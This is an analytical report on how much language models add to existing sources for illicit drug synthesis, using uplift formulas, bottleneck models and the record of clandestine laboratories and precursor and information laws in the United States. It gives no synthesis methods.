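# How Much Language Models Add to Existing Sources on Illicit Chemistry

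## What marginal uplift means and what illicit synthesis requires

Illicit drug synthesis is the manufacture of prohibited drugs from chemicals, outside the licensed pharmaceutical industry. It takes place in clandestine laboratories, which range from kitchens to industrial plants. The people who do the work, called cooks, may or may not have studied chemistry. Cooks were learning from the scientific literature, underground writing and one another decades before there were large language models, which are AI systems trained on very large amounts of text that answer questions in ordinary language. If a model can now explain how to make an illegal drug, how much does that change what people can do?

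The name for that change is marginal uplift: the increase in a person's chance of success that comes from having a model on top of the sources already available. As a formula, with P for probability:

marginal uplift = P(success with the model and existing sources) − P(success with existing sources alone)

The second term is the baseline, which is what the same person could do without the model under assessment. "Success" also needs a definition, because making a few doses of impure product is different from making kilograms for sale. The same subtraction can therefore measure a change in the scale or quality of the result instead of its probability. The difference can also be negative, since a confident wrong answer can spoil work that would otherwise have gone well.

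Not all researchers use "uplift" this way. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) reports that it can mean a gain in capability that may create or amplify risk, as in AI safety, or any measurable improvement from access to AI, as in research on human performance. The paper proposes dropping the loose label "human uplift study" and instead naming the AI system, the outcome, the population and the counterfactual, meaning what those people would have had otherwise.

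### Absolute gain and ratio

Suppose, with invented figures, that a model raises a novice's chance of success from 1% to 3% and an experienced producer's from 40% to 50%. The novice's chance triples, while the producer's grows by a quarter. But the producer gains ten percentage points and the novice only two. Over a thousand attempts by each group, that is 100 extra successes among producers and 20 among novices. "The model triples the chance" and "the model adds two points" can describe the same result, but a reader given only the first can't work out how many more attempts would succeed. For a given gain in points, the ratio becomes very large as the baseline approaches zero, and it is undefined at zero.

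The ratio's one good use is estimating how many people would succeed with a model's help. Police can count the laboratories they find, but there is no count of the people who tried and gave up. If *N* people try and a fraction *p* succeed, the record reflects *Np*. If a model multiplies everyone's chance by the ratio *r*, this becomes *rNp*, so an analyst can estimate the new number of successes without knowing *N* or *p* separately. This works only if *N* stays the same. A model that makes the job look easy might draw in people who would not otherwise have tried, and successes would then rise even if no individual's chance had changed.

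### Why an answer is not yet uplift

Uplift is the difference a model makes to what a person achieves. A correct answer to a chemistry question doesn't establish uplift, because the person may already have known the answer. *Considerations for Governing Open Foundation Models* (Bommasani, Kapoor and colleagues, 2023) raised this objection to early studies of AI and biological weapons. Those studies reported that models gave out dangerous information, but did not acknowledge that Wikipedia and the US National Academies had published the same information. The paper added that each step after obtaining the information, in the laboratory and beyond, requires expertise, equipment and practical experience. A person also has to know what to ask and notice when the answer is wrong.

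A model can provide uplift even when the information is already online. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment guided by more than a hundred experts, accepts that such information is on the internet but finds that models let novices reach it, and fit it to their own situation, faster than they could by searching alone. If people abandon projects because the search is slow and confusing, that speed is uplift. Neither the fact that the information is online nor the fact that a model answered a question shows how much the model adds, because neither compares what people manage to do with and without it.

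### The four inputs

Production requires precursors, equipment, practical skill and information. Precursors are the chemicals that a cook turns into the finished drug. Governments control many of them, and each batch uses them up. Equipment can range from household items to industrial plant, and includes premises where a producer can work without attracting notice.

Much practical skill is tacit knowledge, which people learn by doing or watching and can rarely put fully into writing. For chemistry, *General-Purpose Models for the Chemical Sciences* (Alampara, Aneesh and colleagues, 2026) lists the nuances of a procedure, troubleshooting, and a sense of what is about to go wrong. It also describes "hidden variables", which are conditions that affect an experiment but go unrecorded. One example is seasonal changes in a laboratory's surroundings, which chemists mention only in private, if at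 all. The paper is about professional chemistry. An improvised laboratory has less control over its conditions, so a written procedure probably leaves out even more of what matters there.

The last input is information, which includes the route (the general chemical path from starting materials to product) and knowledge of its hazards and common failures. Unlike a precursor, information isn't used up, and it can be copied with almost no effort.

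A language model supplies information directly, but whether it can also supply the other inputs is disputed. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* holds that models can provide some kinds of tacit knowledge, and cites a study in which o3, an OpenAI model of 2025, outperformed 94% of domain experts at troubleshooting virology protocols. This is evidence that text can convey part of what used to count as skill. However, the study comes from biology, and a person with the right diagnosis still has to carry out the repair by hand. On materials, Jogalekar's opinion article *The Sarin shortcut* (2025) argues that scarce and closely watched precursors, not a shortage of chemical know-how, have kept amateurs from making nerve agents, and that AI now weakens this barrier. The claim about AI is a forecast from what software can do on a screen, and Jogalekar cites no case of a person who got past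 the barrier that way.

How much any of this matters depends on the bottleneck, the input whose shortage limits production. Adding more of the other inputs changes little. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) apply the same idea to models in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, a guide for developers who let anyone download their models. They advise developers to focus particularly on "bottleneck capabilities", the ones that most directly determine whether a given harm can happen.

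### Three kinds of producer

A novice working alone has never made a drug, has no source of precursors and has nobody to ask. A model has the most room to improve this person's information, but the improvement is the least likely to be enough because the other inputs are also missing.

A small producer with some experience already has a method that works, perhaps badly, and often learned it from somebody else. General explanations add little to that. If a model helps, it is more likely to help with a failure the producer cannot explain, or with a change of circumstances that the method does not cover.

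An organised group that can hire chemists already has a high chance of making the drug, so a model can raise that chance only slightly. A model could still save the group wages and time, and a slight improvement in a large operation may add more product to the market than a novice's first success. Scale and quality are therefore better measures of uplift for this group than the chance of success.

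Safety documents group people in different ways, and their categories do not match exactly. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's voluntary rules for managing catastrophic risk, sets one threshold for help with chemical or biological weapons to people with "basic technical backgrounds", such as an undergraduate science degree. It sets another for help to well-resourced teams, such as one with millions of dollars and recent PhDs. Someone with a science degree is well ahead of the novice described above. Tse and colleagues distinguish four tiers, from ordinary users to well-resourced actors, but they rank them mainly by ability to run and adapt AI models, so a highly competent cook may count as an ordinary user while a gifted programmer with no laboratory skill may rank higher.

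The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a continuing debate over whether harmful capabilities mainly make people with expertise more efficient or mainly enable people with little prior knowledge.

### Three baselines

The most common comparison is with ordinary web search. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting tests of AI models in chemistry and biology, describes the typical trial, in which one group has AI tools and a control group has only basic internet access, sometimes restricted to "2023 level online resources". The restriction is necessary because search engines now have AI built in and web pages increasingly contain AI-written text. Participants in the control group may also use a commercial chatbot after hours. Each of these gives the control group some AI help, which would tend to make the measured uplift too small.

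Some developers measure uplift from a fixed date. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company's rules for severe risks, sets its threshold for chemical and biological help to novices relative to the tools available in 2021, according to the forum post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*. Anthropic gives a world with only the best AI models of 2023 as an example baseline for its threshold on well-resourced teams. Uplift measured from a fixed date includes every advance since then, while a baseline that moves forward with each release counts only the newest one.

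An expert acquaintance is a more demanding comparison. Unlike a web page, an expert can watch the work, correct mistakes as they happen and sometimes introduce the producer to suppliers. For a small producer, such an acquaintance is often the realistic alternative to a model; for an organised group, the expert is an employee. Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons is close to this baseline. The threshold is whether a well-resourced team could use the model to do work that would otherwise require recruiting one of a few hundred leading specialists.

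The existing sources also include the best open-weight model already released, meaning one whose parameters anyone can download and run. Nobody can withdraw such a model, so it will always be one of these sources. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), OpenAI compared its own open-weight release with existing open-weight models, among other baselines.

A model's measured uplift can depend on the choice of baseline. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a novice using web search has a 2% chance of success and a new model raises it to 7%, an uplift of five percentage points. If the novice already had an open-weight model and a 6% chance, the same new model adds one point. If the novice knows an experienced cook and starts at 30%, the model might raise the chance to 31%. All three calculations are correct, but the first measures what AI as a whole has contributed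 since web search, the second measures the effect of one company's decision to release one model, and the third measures the benefit to someone who already had an experienced cook to advise them.

### Marginal risk in the debate on open models

This way of thinking came into AI policy through arguments about publication. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (2020) used the term "counterfactual possession" for the extent to which attackers and defenders would have obtained the same knowledge if researchers had not published it. One of its examples was state-run disinformation, where a government with capable researchers of its own gains less from other people's papers.

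The phrase "marginal risk" became common in the dispute over open models at the end of 2023, when governments were considering restricting them. That December, Bommasani and colleagues argued that the critical question was how much risk open models add relative to closed models or to older technologies such as search engines. They found little evidence either way and suggested that controls often work better at later stages, such as when people buy biological materials.

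Two months later, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) set out a procedure for answering the question in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*. An analyst identifies the threat, including the actors and their resources; describes the risk that exists without open models and the defences against it; looks for evidence of added risk; considers how easily society could defend against that added risk; and states the assumptions and uncertainties. They checked seven published misuse analyses against these steps and found six incomplete. In their own preliminary assessments, they judged the added risk low for automated searches for software flaws and considerable for fake sexual images of real people. They also allowed for baselines other than the status quo, such as a more restricted release of the same model.

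Marginal risk is broader than marginal uplift. It concerns harm to society, so it also depends on how many people attempt synthesis, what they do if they succeed and how well defences work.

By 2026 the concept had become part of the guidance on releasing models. Tse and colleagues recommend comparing every open-weight release with existing tools and with proprietary models. They treat the added risk as minimal where a release only repeats what is already cheap and accessible, and reserve the most intensive testing for open models that exceed the best closed ones. They also report that most evaluations still don't make the comparison systematically, although the idea was by then nearly three years old. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists uplift studies and practical thresholds for unacceptable risk among the priorities for biological and chemical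 security.

Judging each release against the last has a known weakness. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that small increases can add up to a large one even when each step looks acceptable. If ten releases each add one percentage point, the total increase is ten points, but no assessment would have recorded more than one.

### What drugs can and cannot tell about chemical weapons

Much of the concern about AI and chemistry is about weapons, for which there is little direct evidence. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, chemical risks have been evaluated less than biological ones, and researchers who test AI assistance with weapons may break national security law or international treaties. They often substitute harmless tasks, such as making a pharmaceutical. Illegal drugs provide another kind of evidence. Police have found thousands of clandestine laboratories,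 forensic chemists have analysed their products, and new laws have repeatedly cut the supply of one input while leaving the others alone. There is no comparable evidence for chemical weapons made outside state programmes. The best-known producer, the Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo, released sarin in the Tokyo subway in 1995. It had money and trained chemists, so it resembles an organised group far more than a lone novice.

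Unlike chemical weapons, illicit drugs have a large market. Drug revenue pays for precursors, equipment and chemists, and newcomers can learn from experienced people in the trade. This raises the baseline for drugs, so a model has less to add. A drug cook who spoils a batch can also try again next week and gain skill with practice, whereas someone planning an attack may get few attempts and little feedback, so good advice could be worth more to them. Drug makers can also succeed commercially with poor chemistry because buyers tolerate impure product.

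These differences suggest that a model might help more with making a weapon than with making a drug. But weapons precursors are scarce, and better information does little for someone who cannot obtain the materials. One successful weapon would also do far more harm than one successful drug synthesis, so an absolute gain too small to notice in the drug trade could still matter a great deal. The drug record is a better guide to which inputs hold producers back, and why, than to how much a model would help someone make a weapon.

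## How a bottleneck limits the value of better information

A producer with perfect instructions and no precursors makes nothing. The simplest formula with this property gives each of the four inputs a probability and multiplies them:

P(success) = p(information) × p(materials) × p(equipment) × p(skill)

"Materials" here means usable precursors, and each term is the chance that the producer has enough of that input for the job. The table applies the formula to a novice and an organised group, using invented figures.

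| Case | Information | Materials | Equipment | Skill | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novice | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 1.2% |
| Novice, better information | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 2.2% |
| Novice, better information and skill | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 4.3% |
| Organised group | 0.95 | 0.3 | 0.95 | 0.9 | 24.4% |
| Organised group, perfect information | 1 | 0.3 | 0.95 | 0.9 | 25.7% |
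| Organised group, better materials | 0.95 | 0.45 | 0.95 | 0.9 | 36.6% |

Better information makes the novice 1.8 times as likely to succeed, but this adds only one percentage point, and about 98 novices in 100 still fail. Perfect information makes the group only 1.05 times as likely to succeed, yet this adds 1.3 points. The gain from information equals the improvement in p(information) multiplied by the other three terms, whose product is 0.024 for the novice and 0.257 for the group. The same improvement in p(information) would therefore add more than ten times as much to the group's chance of success. The group gains so little because it already knows nearly everything it needs.

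The formula also limits how much improving any one input can help. The novice's chance of success would be 2.4% with perfect information, 4% with perfect materials, and 12% with perfect skill. The bottleneck is the input with the lowest probability, so a language model matters most if it improves an input other than information. If it also coaches the novice well enough to double p(skill), the chance of success rises to 4.3%, and more than two-thirds of the total gain depends on the coaching. For the group, raising p(materials) from 0.3 to 0.45 adds 12 percentage points, about nine times as much as perfect information would.

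In *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, Righetti (2025) reports a similar view from many of the experts he interviewed, who told him that no single technical barrier stops every attempt and that removing one would not make success certain. Righetti adds that removing several barriers can have a multiplicative effect, as it does for the novice who gains both information and skill.

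### The O-ring theory of production

Economists have used the same multiplication to explain why some firms and countries produce so much more than others. Kremer (1993), in *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development*, took the name from the space shuttle Challenger, which had thousands of components and exploded because one kind, the O-rings, malfunctioned at the launch temperature. In his formula a product requires *n* tasks, and expected output is

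E(y) = k^α × (q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ) × n × B

where *k* is capital, α governs how strongly output responds to capital, and *B* is output per worker with one unit of capital when everyone performs perfectly. Each *q* is the share of the product's maximum value that survives, on average, one worker's performance of one task. A *q* of 0.95 can mean a 5% chance of ruining the product, or a product that always loses 5% of its value. The formula therefore covers poor quality as well as outright failure, which suits a trade whose buyers accept impure drugs.

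In Kremer's example, *q* halves in two tasks, which cuts both output and the return on improving any other task by 75%. Someone with poor materials and poor skill therefore gains little from better instructions. A firm that does everything else well will bid the most for a good worker in the last position, so in equilibrium skilled people work together. Applied to drugs, the theory predicts that good chemists tend to join groups that already have good suppliers and equipment. But Kremer was explaining legal economies, and he shows that matching becomes imperfect when employers cannot observe skill, a problem shared by any illegal group that cannot check a chemist's references.

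Shortening a process also raises the chance of success, proportionally more for weaker producers. A weaker producer with an 80% chance of success at each step completes an eight-step process 17% of the time and a four-step process 41% of the time. For a stronger producer with a 95% chance at each step, the rates are 66% and 81%. Halving the number of steps therefore multiplies the weaker producer's chance by 2.4 and the stronger producer's by 1.2. *Who Should We Fear More*, a paper on biological risk, reaches a related result by modeling a chain of independent steps. In its model, powerful actors are the most likely source of an event even though weak actors are far more numerous, but weak actors can quickly overtake them as the number of necessary steps falls.

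### Inputs that replace one another

In the multiplicative formula, more information never reduces the need for skill. In practice a cook with good troubleshooting advice may need less experience, and a group with money can hire someone who has it. Economists describe such trade-offs with a production function that has a constant elasticity of substitution, which *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI* (2026) applies to technology (*A*) and human skill (*H*):

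Y = [αA^ρ + (1 − α)H^ρ]^(1/ρ)

In this formula, α is the weight on technology, and ρ determines how easily one input can replace the other. The elasticity of substitution is 1/(1 − ρ). When ρ equals 1, the inputs are perfect substitutes. As ρ approaches zero, the formula becomes a weighted product, and as ρ falls towards minus infinity, the result comes to depend only on the scarcer input.

Suppose *A* is information and *H* is practical skill, with equal weights. If a language model raises information from 0.5 to 0.9 while skill stays at 0.1, output rises from 0.30 to 0.50 when the two are perfect substitutes, from 0.22 to 0.30 when they multiply, and from 0.17 to 0.18 when ρ is −1. Output does not rise at all when only the scarcer input counts. Much of the disagreement about whether written advice can replace practice is about ρ, and testing the quality of the advice won't resolve it.

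*The Economics of Bicycles for the Mind* (Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb, 2025) assumes that cognitive tools replace implementation skill and may or may not complement judgment, depending on the tool. The first assumption is more plausible for office work than for a laboratory, where a tool can plan the work but the cook still has to do it by hand.

A language model can also improve the other inputs indirectly, by saving time. *O-Ring Automation* (Gans and Goldfarb, 2026) describes a worker who divides a fixed amount of time among tasks whose qualities multiply. When a machine takes over one task, the worker spends the freed time on the rest and does them better. Similarly, a novice who spends fewer weeks searching might practise more, so p(skill) could rise even if the language model taught no skill. The paper concludes that analysts should look at the structure of bottlenecks, not at the average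 share of tasks that machines can do. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (2026) likewise finds that the share of steps exposed to AI can mislead when the steps depend on one another. A language model that answers nine-tenths of the questions about a process may still not help with its hardest step.

### Failures that come together

Kremer assumes that workers' mistakes are independent. Among drug producers, skill and access to materials are probably correlated, since an experienced partner may bring both skill and a supplier. Suppose half of all producers have good contacts, with a 50% chance of getting materials and a 90% chance of having enough skill, while the other half have a 10% chance of each. Then 45% of the well-connected half and 1% of the other half have both, which averages to 23% of all producers. Multiplying the average chances, 30% for materials and 50% for skill, would give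 only 15%.

Multiplying averages therefore understates how many people can use better information and does not show who they are. If p(information) rises from 0.5 to 0.9 and equipment is no obstacle, the well-connected producers gain 18 percentage points and the others less than half a point. An analyst can correct for this by making each probability conditional on the inputs already in place, or by calculating the result separately for each group. Righetti makes separate estimates for people with doctorates in laboratory biology, people with science degrees and everyone else.

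Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) warn in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* that when a problem is split into narrow steps, the experts estimating them may each picture a different path to the outcome, so their combined figures don't describe a coherent scenario. Using four inputs is crude, but people can at least agree on what each one means.

### Repeated attempts

The table gives the chance of success in one attempt. Over *n* independent attempts, the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − P)ⁿ. After ten attempts, the novice's chance is 11% without better information and 20% with it, a gain of about eight points, compared with one point for a single attempt. The organised group's chance rises from 94% to 95%. The novice therefore gains far more than the group over ten attempts, the reverse of the result for one attempt. Righetti accounts for persistence with a curve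 showing what fraction of people would still be trying after each additional month.

The calculation overstates the novice's chances, because attempts are rarely independent. Someone without a supplier this month will probably have none next month. If 30% of novices can always get materials and the other 70% never can, ten attempts bring average success to 10% without better information and 16% with it, and average success can't exceed 30% however many attempts they make. Each attempt also uses up precursors and brings another chance of arrest. On the other hand, people learn from failure. A language model that correctly explains what went wrong makes the next attempt more likely to succeed, and the formula omits this effect because it holds *P* constant.

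### When only the scarcest input counts

Under a stricter rule, the chance of success equals the lowest of the four probabilities instead of their product. The novice's chance is then 10%, limited by skill, and the group's is 30%, limited by materials. Better information doesn't raise either chance until the limiting factor improves. *Intermediate Goods, Weak Links, and Superstars*, a paper on economic development, describes a milder version, in which a problem at any point in a production chain can cut output substantially if the inputs are complements.

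Which rule fits depends on what success means. Multiplication is more natural for the probability of making any drug at all, because each input is a separate chance to fail. The minimum is often closer for the amount produced. A group with precursors for one batch makes one batch, however many chemists it employs. Better information can still raise output if it reduces waste, but it can't turn one batch's worth of precursors into ten. The value of a language model to an organised group may therefore depend heavily on whether the group is short of precursors, and changes in the law provide evidence about that.

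### From one producer to a market

When a new producer succeeds, the total supply of a drug may barely change. The National Research Council's *Informing America's Policy on Illegal Drugs* (2001) explains the standard competitive theory using coca farms. If enforcement closes one farm, the price rises until another opens, and total supply returns to its old level. By the same theory, a new producer pushes the price down slightly until another producer gives up, and the main change is in who makes the drug.

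This reasoning depends on easy entry and plentiful resources. If precursors are scarce, displacement is still nearly complete, because newcomers compete with existing producers for the same limited stock. But if a lack of know-how kept people out, established producers may have been charging well above their costs, and newcomers with a language model could add to supply and lower the price. Displacement is therefore likely to be smallest where information was the bottleneck.

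Actual drug markets are also less orderly than the theory. The National Research Council reports that cocaine prices in New York varied greatly within a few blocks, and that a street gang elsewhere set retail prices 25% to 150% above its marginal cost. In a market this fragmented, a new producer may reach customers no one else was serving. *Does tougher enforcement make drugs more expensive?* notes that most research covers well-established markets, and suggests that enforcement may work best against new ones, while buyers and sellers are still trying to find each other. The first producer of a drug in a new market displaces no other producer of that drug, although buyers may switch from a different drug.

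Supply can also rise without new producers if a language model lowers production costs. The effect depends on production's share of the retail price. Reuter, in *Supply-Side Drug Control*, calls illegal drugs extraordinarily expensive relative to their production costs, and the National Research Council reports retail prices that may be 100 times the farm price for cocaine and perhaps 1,000 times for heroin. Suppose production makes up 1% of the retail price. If a language model halves that cost and sellers pass on the whole saving, the retail price falls by 0.5%. The National Research Council gives a range of −0.59 to −2.5 for the price elasticity of cocaine consumption, so cocaine use would rise by 0.3% to 1.3%.

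That estimate could be far too low. The National Research Council could not establish whether a change in price near the source changes the retail price by the same dollar amount or by the same percentage. If it is the same percentage, halving the cost of production would halve the retail price. Cocaine and heroin also begin as crops and often cross several borders, while a synthetic drug made close to its buyers may go through fewer middlemen, so production could be a larger share of its price.

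Risk adds more to the price of illegal drugs than production does. The National Research Council cites an estimate that enforcement accounts for 60–70% of the retail price of cocaine, mostly because dealers demand compensation for the danger. A language model that made producers harder to catch could therefore lower costs more than one that improved their chemistry. Police foil a large fraction of bomb plots, and GovAI's *AI and Bomb Plots* notes that AI could make plotters harder to detect, for example by reducing their need to contact other people. It is uncertain whether the same holds for drug producers, who must still deal with suppliers and buyers.

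Prices are a poor guide to any of these effects. Caulkins and Reuter (2010), in *How Drug Enforcement Affects Drug Prices*, note that the risk of incarceration for an American drug dealer rose fivefold or more over 25 years while cocaine and heroin prices fell substantially. They still think that prices reflect risk on average in the long run, but find that other forces can outweigh risk for long enough to matter. A fall in prices after the spread of language models would therefore not show that the models caused it.

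Supply can also rise without new producers if existing ones adapt faster to restrictions. When governments restrict one place or method, producers move to another. Jürgen Ebner, the acting chief of Europol, the European Union's police agency, calls this a "waterbed effect" (quoted in Miron 2026). The National Research Council argues that the result depends on how quickly producers resume work and how quickly governments notice. Suppose, with invented figures again, that a new control halves output for twelve months. If language models shorten the disruption to nine months, producers make an extra six weeks' worth of normal output.

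### Expected added harm

These considerations fit into one formula:

expected added harm = number of people who try × change in chance of success × scale of each success × share not displaced

The result is the amount of drug that would not otherwise have reached users. Estimating the injuries or deaths it causes also requires an estimate of harm per dose, which may fall if better information makes the product purer.

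Suppose there are 1,000 novices and 20 organised groups, with the gains from information shown in the table. A successful novice makes one unit and a successful group makes 1,000. Half of the novices' extra output is assumed to add to total supply, because they reach neglected customers, but only a tenth of the groups' does. The novices then add 1,000 × 0.0096 × 1 × 0.5, or about 5 units, and the groups add 20 × 0.0128 × 1,000 × 0.1, or about 26. The groups account for most of the added supply even though their ratio of improvement is much smaller, but different assumptions about scale or displacement could reverse that.

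The formula holds the number of people and the scale of production fixed, but a language model could change both. If it attracted 500 more novices, they would add about 11 successes, more than the 10 extra successes among the original thousand. Raising each successful group's output by 5% would add as much supply as perfect information did.

A human uplift trial measures the change in the chance of success, often for only part of the task. In a trial that marked written plans, the novice's chance of success would rise from 50% to 90%. In a trial that supplied materials and equipment but left participants to do the work, it would rise from 5% to 9%. Outside the trial, where novices must find everything themselves, it rises from 1.2% to 2.2%. The same improvement in information therefore adds 40, 4 or 1 percentage points.

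The ratio is 1.8 in all three cases, which is a reason to report it. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) lists trial results as ratios, including 2.53 and 4.16. But a trial's ratio holds in the real world only if the inputs multiply and the language model doesn't change the inputs the trial left out. Under the minimum rule, a written test could show a ratio of 1.8 when the true ratio was 1.

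Righetti's estimates show how the increase in risk can differ from the improvement measured in a trial. He supposes that AI raises the share of science graduates who can complete a difficult laboratory task from about 1% to 11%, an elevenfold increase, and also helps with planning. The annual probability of the attack he studies then rises about sevenfold, from 0.15% to 1.0%. His calculation includes a separate term for people who would succeed under a trial's ideal conditions but fail outside the trial, where they have to set up a laboratory and avoid the police.

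Murray and colleagues divide risk into the number of actors, the attempts each makes, the probability of success and the damage from each success. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), the companion paper on cyberattacks, attributes the estimated effect of AI to all four factors rather than mainly to one. The paper advises against using its exact figures for decisions. Cyberattacks need no chemical precursors, so AI can increase the number of attempts more easily than it can for synthesis. Still, a study that measures only the probability of success would miss the other three factors.

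*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) recommends deriving the definition of uplift from an explicit model of the risk. For illicit drugs, that model needs a term for displacement, the amount of a producer's output that replaces someone else's, because drug producers compete for customers. Neither Righetti nor Murray and colleagues include this term, since attackers do not compete for customers. Estimating displacement requires evidence from the market.

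## What published sources offered before language models

The baseline for illicit chemistry includes scientific journals and patents, underground books, web forums and personal instruction.

Journals and patents, the oldest of these sources, are written for trained chemists with proper laboratories and leave out what a professional would already know. A patent also serves to secure a legal right, which doesn't require teaching a beginner. Underground writers address people with no training and explain more, but no editor or reviewer checks their chemistry. Readers of a web forum can ask questions and correct one another, but they usually don't know who is answering, and a confident reply may come from someone who has never made the drug. Personal instruction can pass on practical skill that no text conveys, but it requires knowing someone who can do the work and is willing to teach it.

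### Production before the web

*Clandestine Drug Laboratory Situation in the United States* (Frank, 1983) reviews seizures from 1978 to 1981 to show forensic chemists what kinds of laboratory to expect. Yearly figures appear in *Seizures of illegal drug laboratories by the Drug Enforcement Administration*, a table in the Sourcebook of Criminal Justice Statistics. In fiscal years 1978 to 1981, before the web existed, the agency seized 831 laboratories, about 200 a year. Just over half of them made methamphetamine.

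Production also grew quickly in this period. DEA agents seized 32 laboratories in fiscal year 1975 and 419 in 1985, though some of the increase may only reflect harder searching. In 1978 more of the seized laboratories made PCP, a hallucinogen, than any other drug, but in 1979 agents seized 137 methamphetamine laboratories and 53 PCP laboratories. Producers made this switch using print and personal contacts.

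GAO, the US Congress's audit office, focused on precursors rather than information as the way to stop illicit drug manufacture. Its 1981 report *Stronger Crackdown Needed on Clandestine Laboratories Manufacturing Dangerous Drugs* called the DEA's liaison programme on precursors the most important tool for finding and suppressing laboratories, and criticised the agency for not making full use of it.

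### The web as an information shock

The web then made instructions far easier to find, which worried officials. At a U.S. Senate (1999) hearing on methamphetamine, one statement warned of "countless" websites with detailed instructions. *Drugs, Youth, and the Internet* (2002), a bulletin from the Justice Department's National Drug Intelligence Center, claimed that even the most inexperienced producer could easily get the instructions, chemicals and equipment to make many illegal drugs at home. It predicted that drug-related threats to young people would multiply as more of them went online. In an October 2005 speech, the DEA said the internet had spread the methods used in small methamphetamine laboratories.

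The laboratory numbers seem to support the officials. Drug Policy Facts' *Growth of Clandestine Drug Laboratories in the US* quotes Justice Department figures for DEA-funded cleanups, and DEA testimony from August 2000 covers the district around Kansas City. The table compares both with the growth before the web.

| What officials counted | Earlier figure | Later figure | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
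| Laboratories seized by the DEA | 32 (1975) | 419 (1985) | 13 times |
| Cleanups funded by the DEA | about 400 (1992) | more than 6,400 (2001) | 16 times |
| Laboratories seized, Kansas City district | 3 (1992) | more than 590 (1999) | about 200 times |

Cleanups grew sixteenfold in the nine years when the web was spreading, but seizures had grown thirteenfold in ten years without it, so growth on that scale does not by itself show the web's influence. The Kansas City ratio looks extreme partly because it starts from only three laboratories in 1992. The basis of the count may also have changed, since the 1992 figure in the testimony covers laboratories seized by the DEA's own office, while the 1999 figure covers all those seized in its area. A national database of laboratories opened only in January 1999, and some local forces were still not submitting all their reports.

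Officials also gave other explanations. A second U.S. Senate statement from 1999 attributed the rise in small producers to surging demand, low cost and widening profit margins. Even the DEA's 2005 speech mentioned easily available ingredients and a simple process along with the instructions.

Police seizures from 1999 suggest that a lack of information was not the main thing limiting production of drugs whose instructions were online. The National Drug Intelligence Center found abundant information on making MDMA (ecstasy) and readily available recipes for LSD. Yet more than 99% of the 6,400 laboratories seized that year were making methamphetamine, according to DEA testimony. A possible reason, based on the Center's bulletin, is that most of the precursors for MDMA were under federal control and making LSD required the knowledge and skills of a trained chemist. The comparison is not conclusive,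 because imports may have met the demand for those drugs and their laboratories may have been harder to find.

The bulletin's one example of people caught using online instructions involves two doctoral students in chemistry, one in Georgia and one in Arizona, who made drugs and precursors and emailed each other about their progress. The web may well have helped them, but they were already trained and could consult each other, so their case is weak evidence of how much it helped novices.

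The web may still have mattered a great deal for methamphetamine in particular. Suppose, with invented figures, that it raised a typical novice's p(information) from 0.3 to 0.9 while easier supply raised p(materials) from 0.2 to 0.6. If these probabilities multiply, the chance of success rises ninefold, and either change alone would have tripled it. National totals can't show how much of such a rise came from each cause. A better test would compare places that went online at different times under the same precursor rules.

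Later events partly separate the effects of the two inputs. In Oklahoma, laboratory seizures fell by 51% in the year to March 2005, and DEA testimony attributed the drop mainly to the state's own measures. The instructions were still online, so plentiful information was not enough to keep the laboratories going, although it could have helped start them.

Laboratory counts are also a poor measure of the quantity of drugs produced. The Kansas City laboratories produced insignificant amounts compared with the large "super labs" in California. If the web mainly brought in people who cooked for themselves and a few friends, it could have multiplied the number of laboratories while barely changing the national supply.

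### The attempt to ban instructions

In 1999 some members of Congress tried to restrict the information itself. Their proposal, part of a wider bill on methamphetamine, would have made it a crime to teach the manufacture of a controlled drug, or to distribute information about its manufacture or use, if the person intended the information to be used for a federal crime or knew that the recipient planned to use it for one (Congressional Record, 1999). The maximum sentence was ten years in prison. According to a commentary published by FEE, an American free-market foundation, the Senate passed the bill unanimously, and one supporter in the House said he did not even expect a court challenge.

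Opponents of the bill thought the courts would strike it down. In May 2000 the American Civil Liberties Union and groups representing booksellers, writers and internet users set out their objections in the ACLU's *Sign-on Letter to the House on the "Methamphetamine Anti-Proliferation Act of 1999"* (2000). Because the bill covered information about manufacture "in whole or in part", they asked whether a person could be liable for teaching the use of a Bunsen burner. They feared that prosecutors would try to prove criminal intent by pointing to lawful speech, such as a website owner's support for legalising drugs. They also cited *Brandenburg v. Ohio*, the 1969 Supreme Court decision that protects even the advocacy of crime unless the speaker means to provoke imminent illegal action and is likely to succeed, which would rarely be true of a book or website.

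They also objected that information on making methamphetamine had been public since about 1925, and that the government could not constitutionally suppress what was already in the public domain. This legal argument doesn't depend on who can understand the information, but that does matter for uplift, because a novice can use a plain-language web page but not a passage written for chemists, even though both are public.

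In July 2000 the House Judiciary Committee removed the ban, which never became law. In *Committee Removes Constitutionally Questionable Provisions of ‘Anti-Meth’ Bill* (2000), NORML, a group that campaigns for marijuana law reform, credited pressure from civil liberties, health and privacy advocates. The bill in the committee's *Methamphetamine and Club Drug Anti-Proliferation Act of 2000* (2000) includes heavier sentences, police training and tighter limits on retail sales of products containing precursors, but no ban on information. That September the House passed the Children's Health Act by 394 votes to 25, according to Voteview's *106th Congress > House > Vote 1102* (2000). The Congressional Record shows that a member of the committee told the House that the act's methamphetamine provisions were "substantially similar" to the committee's bill.

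Congress therefore tightened control of precursors but did not restrict information. Even if the ban had passed and worked, it would probably have been a weak natural experiment in restricting information while other inputs stayed the same. It applied only where someone intended or knew of a crime, so most journals, patents and textbooks would have remained available, and American law could not have removed websites abroad.

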